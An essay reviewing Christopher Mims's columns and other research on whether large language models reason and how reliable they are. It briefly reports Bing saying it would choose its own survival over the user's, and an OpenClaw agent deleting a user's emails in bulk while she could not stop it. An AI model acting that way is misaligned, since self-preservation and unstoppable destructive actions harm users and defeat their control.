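In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in performance. They argue that a model that was really reasoning would get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests the model is following rules of thumb. But small errors made at a steady rate would also produce a sudden drop, as their own calculation for the Tower of Hanoi implies.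 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that a quirk of training caused the Apple results and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. Utsho and colleagues didn't test models that recent, so their study neither confirms nor refutes his claim.

Engineers can also work around the errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. The system gave each move to a separate set of model calls, took a vote among the answers and threw out suspicious ones. The researchers still think that a single model working alone would almost surely fail over that many moves. Developers overcame the limits on this puzzle in practice within months, as Mollick had thought they might.

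The June column's other main study came from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested AI agents on 19 kinds of sales and service work. The leading agents succeeded at about 58 percent of tasks that required one response and 35 percent of those that took a conversation. These results were a good reason not to hand customers over to an agent in mid-2025, but they don't show why the agents failed. The agents did best at carrying out set workflows, where the top ones passed 83 percent, which fits poorly with the column's claim that today's models are bad at following explicit instructions.

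### A proof that nobody had written

In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved the answer Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model cannot have memorized this result, because nobody had found it before. If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, the finished proof is an example of it.

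Skeptics answer that a sound proof doesn't show how the model found it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, from July 2026, describes several studies of the steps that reasoning models write before they answer. In a 2025 study of open models, between 30 and 60 percent of the steps had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of them barely hurt performance. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could sometimes replace written steps.

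Kambhampati thinks reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He thinks the written steps work like mumbling to oneself to jog the memory, making the model more likely to retrieve useful pieces from its training and combine them into an answer, which a checker can then verify. He does not deny that the models work, and said "We are in wondrous times" about the unit distance result.

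These studies are good evidence against treating the written steps as a record of how the model got its answer, but much weaker evidence that it didn't reason. Much of the network's computation never appears as text, and some of that could be reasoning. The studies also tested mostly open models on benchmark questions, and those models may need written steps less on familiar problems than a stronger model does on a new one. Outsiders can't settle this for the unit distance proof, or check Bubeck's claim that the model was "reasoning like a human would", because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the steps.

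One difficulty for Kambhampati's account is that mathematicians also build proofs from techniques they have learned. If a model can retrieve and combine such techniques well enough to settle a problem that had been open for 80 years, and this still counts only as retrieval, it is unclear what result would count as reasoning.

### Thinking like a person and matching one

Mims conflates two claims in his columns: that language models don't think as people do, and that they therefore can't reach human-level results. The evidence for the first is fairly strong. Mitchell gives an example from another Apple study, a word problem about someone who picks kiwis on three days. Models did substantially worse when the problem included the irrelevant fact that five of the kiwis were small. She concludes that whatever world models these systems have "are not like ours". But nobody has a complete account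 of human thought to compare them with. Michael Dyer, a retired AI professor, commented under Mims's April column that a driver's memory of the local roads is also messier than a street map.

Even if language models work by strange methods, it does not follow that their performance has a ceiling. In the 1990s a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which is not how people play. Mims's argument also needs the premise, which he took from Vafa in April, that models that rely on rules of thumb struggle with anything even slightly outside their training.

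*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) still supports that premise. It reports that a model trained to derive its answers did so 85 percent of the time on familiar problems, but less than half the time on harder ones in the same format. The researchers then looked for training that would lead the model to derive its answers on the harder problems too, so they do not treat the failure as permanent. The unit distance proof shows that a model can go well beyond its training in at least one demanding field. The model did so without meeting the conditions in Mims's reply to his reader. Kambhampati says that reasoning models are still language models with more specialized training, and that "there is no extra magic". Mims was therefore wrong if he meant that this kind of system could not do original work at the level of human experts.

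Mathematics suits such systems, however, because a proof is either correct or not. Most jobs offer no such test, so a wrong answer may go unnoticed, and how a model reaches its answer matters more. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason" because people could then trust a model where they can't check it.

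## Are errors a lasting limit?

Mims has changed his view of AI's errors more than his view of anything else. In February 2023 he described chatbot users as test subjects, and in April 2026 he explained why AI had become more reliable than ever.

Two weeks after Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, Mims (2023) wrote in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs* that the companies were "running a massive experiment" on the public. Altman had called OpenAI's tools "somewhat broken" and said the company had to show them to the world early to get them right. More than a million people in 169 countries already had access to the new Bing. In long conversations it had produced some alarming replies, including one that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's, so Microsoft had capped conversations at six questions.

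Mims complained that the companies gained from the experiment while the public carried the risk. Paid reviewers assessed what users typed and what the chatbot answered, and their judgments helped train the next version, so the first company to release a chatbot got a lead over its rivals. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told him that new drugs and vehicles have to meet standards before the public gets them, and that AI had no such standards. Mims allowed that there might be no other way to introduce the technology at scale. He asked "At what price?" but did not say that the companies should have waited.

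By Mims's account, research by Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, shows that people learning about something new form a lasting opinion within a narrow window. If a chatbot confidently gives them false information in that window, a later correction may not undo the harm. On this view, fixing the chatbot a month later doesn't help the people it misled. Kidd compared the release of chatbots to putting a chemical in the drinking water to find out whether it causes cancer. The size of the harm depends on how often people asked about subjects new to them and believed a wrong answer, and the column has no figures for that.

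By May 2024 Mims was treating errors as an economic problem. He wrote that someone knowledgeable had to check AI's output because it still invented facts. A company that needs an expert to check the work can't save the expert's salary, though the expert may get more done. He has kept to this view. SRI's *PARC Forum*, an event page for a 2026 talk about his book, lists the ability to "recognize when AI is wrong" among the traits shared by the people who benefit most from AI.

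### The models that made more things up

In June 2025 Mims wrote that the newest reasoning models "actually hallucinate more than their predecessors". He gave no figures and named no models, but OpenAI had published error rates for some of its models that April. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, its reasoning model o1 gave false answers 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the newer o3 and 48 percent for the smaller o4-mini.

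So Mims was right about those models, but o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59 percent to 47 percent. According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, so more of them are true and more are false. A model that gives more correct answers than its predecessor can still give more wrong ones if it attempts every question.

Mims concluded that one of the biggest dangers of AI is that people trust it too much, and so depend on it where a failure would matter most. Jorge Ortiz, an engineering professor at Rutgers, told him that AI's ideas need "quite a bit of auditing", and that for taxes he would rather use something like TurboTax than ChatGPT. Ortiz also thought models might improve if they made better use of conventional software, one of the remedies Mims described ten months later.

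Metz and Weise (2025), in *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*, quoted Amr Awadallah, who runs the AI company Vectara, as saying that models "will always hallucinate" and that this "will never go away". The rise in errors they reported reversed that summer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that answers from its reasoning mode, with web search on, were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. Awadallah could still be right that there will always be some errors, but the rise that Mims reported lasted for one generation of OpenAI's models.

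### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), published a month after GPT-5, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute false statements to two sources, one in each stage of training.

The first is pretraining. Some facts follow a pattern that the model can learn, such as the spelling of common words. Others are arbitrary, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous, and the model can only know them if it has seen them often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that, even if the training data is perfectly accurate, the model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at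 all.

The proof covers models that always answer. A model could avoid the errors by saying that it doesn't know. The second source of hallucinations is that developers' tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model's guess at a birthday has a 10 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess.

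Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, a mistake costs three points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is above 0.75. Below that, the model does better to abstain.

OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52 percent, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but it would rank slightly lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

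The paper shows that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that must answer everything, though some readers took it as proof that errors can't be avoided. Illinois Tech's library cites it in a guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, and tells students, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable". Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system made of a database and a calculator that answers "I don't know" to anything else. It would never hallucinate but would be of little use. A chatbot that declines half of all questions is also less useful, so developers have to choose how many errors to accept in return for more answers.

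The error rate also depends heavily on the subject. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, even the best tools make some false statements however people use them. But it also cites a study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 percent of its academic references when asked about science with a broad consensus. That fits the theory, because settled facts appear many times in the training data.

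Fewer errors don't remove the danger of overtrust, and may increase it. People who find that every third answer is false will learn to check, but if only 0.6 percent are false, or about one in 170, they will probably stop checking long before they reach an error that matters.

### Good enough for most people

In January 2026, Mims reported a much more favorable judgment in *Our AI Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed*. Ram Bala, who teaches AI at Santa Clara University, told him that chatbots had been too error-prone two years earlier to be broadly useful but were now ready for wide use. Bala credited advances in reducing hallucinations and in connecting models to other software. He also runs a company that builds AI applications, so he has an interest in making this claim, and the column includes no error rates.

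Mims's own claim in the column was that there was a "huge gap" between what AI could already do and what most people did with it, and that closing the gap would take years. Ethan Mollick calls the unused part "capability overhang". Bala's team was building an app for Sun World, a California company that develops new varieties of fruit, to let growers ask an AI agent questions. Other AI models had first organized the scientific literature and agronomists' advice that the agent would draw on, so that it would not have to depend on the chatbot's built-in knowledge of grapes.

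In another of Mims's examples, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found that a short program could repeatedly ask it to improve the code it had already written. They named this the Ralph Wiggum technique, after the dim but persistent boy in "The Simpsons". Mims wrote that it produced "finished, bug-free programs without human intervention". That claim is too strong, because repetition removes only the bugs that the model or its tests can detect. It is also surprising from Mims, because his book, published later the same month, includes this law, in Penguin Random House's wording: "AI can't create finished products, but it's great at prototypes."

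The book, *How to AI*, sets out 24 such laws. Another is that AI is "an assistant, not a replacement", and a third is that it isn't creative but can help the user be creative. The publisher describes AI as "merely software" that is great at some things and terrible at others, "at least right now". If the laws hold only for now, they describe current products rather than lasting limits.

Mims also proposes replacing "artificial intelligence" with "simulated intelligence". In a passage that LLRX's *Book Review* quotes, he says the new term is a reminder that AI can fool people into thinking it is intelligent in the way they are, when "at a fundamental level" it is very different. The reviewer, writing for lawyers, takes this as a reason to treat AI output as a draft and verify it. That is good advice, but AI's error rate is a better reason to follow it than the name is.

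His advice to managers is similarly cautious. In SmartBrief's *"How To AI" author Christopher Mims makes AI approachable for business leaders*, he suggests starting by having AI record every meeting and then asking it for insights. Even this can go wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions research showing that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription system, had made up passages in transcripts of medical conversations. In most offices, people who attended the meeting would notice such errors.

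Mims took a firmer position in March 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He predicted that the idea of giving AI "total control of my computer and therefore my entire life" would look foolish in retrospect, and that those who went along with it would look as dumb as the television host Jimmy Fallon did holding up a picture of his Bored Ape. Bored Apes were a series of cartoon apes that sold for large sums during a craze for digital collectibles.

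Krebs (2026) had described such a case earlier that month. Meta's director of AI safety had installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and it began deleting emails from her inbox in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Krebs also reported a professional security tester's warning that many users had left the assistant's control page exposed to the internet, where outsiders could read private data.

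A reader can check a chatbot's doubtful answer before relying on it, but an agent can delete a message before anyone has a chance to catch the mistake. An error rate that is acceptable in a chatbot may therefore be far too high in an agent with full access to a computer. Mims's view in March is consistent with what he reported in January, since one can think chatbots are dependable enough to answer questions and still refuse to give an agent that access.

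### How tools reduce errors

In April 2026 Mims published *Three Reasons AI Is Now More Reliable Than Ever*. His first reason is better information. Developers pay specialists such as doctors and lawyers to write questions and good answers, then train the model on them. This helps most with the subjects the specialists cover. For other subjects, the model can search the web. It writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds their text to the model's input. The model can then answer from those pages instead of relying on its memory of the training data. This directly addresses the birthday example that Kalai and colleagues describe, provided the birthday is online. The model can still pick a bad page or misread a good one, but the user can open the link and check.

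The second is that models now hand calculations to ordinary software. A model asked for the interest on a loan can write a short program, have the computer run it, and copy the result into its answer. The computer does the arithmetic exactly, so it no longer matters much that a language model works out 226 − 68 with a collection of overlapping rules. In 2023 Mims wrote that the simplest way to make ChatGPT "confidently spout nonsense" was to ask it math questions. The model can still set up the calculation incorrectly, for example by using a monthly interest rate where it needs a yearly one, and its answer will then be wrong even though the arithmetic is right.

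The third is that models check one another. One model drafts an answer, another looks for mistakes, and the first revises. If a model gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and the checker misses a fifth of those errors, only 2 percent of the answers would be wrong and uncaught. But this assumes that the checker is no worse on the questions the first model gets wrong. Two models trained on similar text will often make the same mistakes, so the checker will approve some of the first model's wrong answers.

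Mims cites OpenAI's figure of 26 percent fewer factual errors. This relative figure doesn't measure how many errors remain, and its importance depends on the length of the task. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake spoils the result, an agent that gets 1 percent of steps wrong finishes 37 percent of such jobs correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 26 percent fewer errors, it gets 0.74 percent of steps wrong and finishes 48 percent correctly, so it still fails at more than half of them.

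He concludes that the improvement is real but that it is not human-like reasoning. Both parts seem correct, but the second matters less than he suggests. Customers buy the whole system, including its search engine and calculator, so the fair comparison is with an accountant who has a spreadsheet and a colleague to read the draft. The Apple study that Mims relied on in June 2025 had models write out every move themselves, which was a reasonable way to study the models but a poor guide to what a product could do.

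The model's own weaknesses still matter in some work, even when it has tools. The model itself has to recognize that it needs a tool, choose the right one and judge whether the result makes sense. On a question such as whether a proposed merger is wise, the system is about as good as the model's judgment, and the second model that checks its answer has similar judgment.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests whole systems on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

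The best agent in that first test, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Manus combines several companies' models, and Mims used it in his January column as an example of how combined models can do more than a single model. Many of the agents' failures were basic, such as corrupted files, missing parts and videos that stopped too early. These results matched Mims's law that AI can't create finished products.

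It soon became inaccurate. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, now the best system, had delivered acceptable finished work on 41.3 percent of projects. The same table gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The law does not hold in general, but a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed still has to inspect them all, which is the point Mims made about experts in 2024.

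Eight days later, Epoch AI published a harder test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

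Epoch AI is a single employer with demanding standards, and a model that scores 82 percent may still save its staff a good deal of time. The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. These failures are not hallucinations, and a web search or a calculator would not fix them. The models also chose their own output over better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on models to check models.
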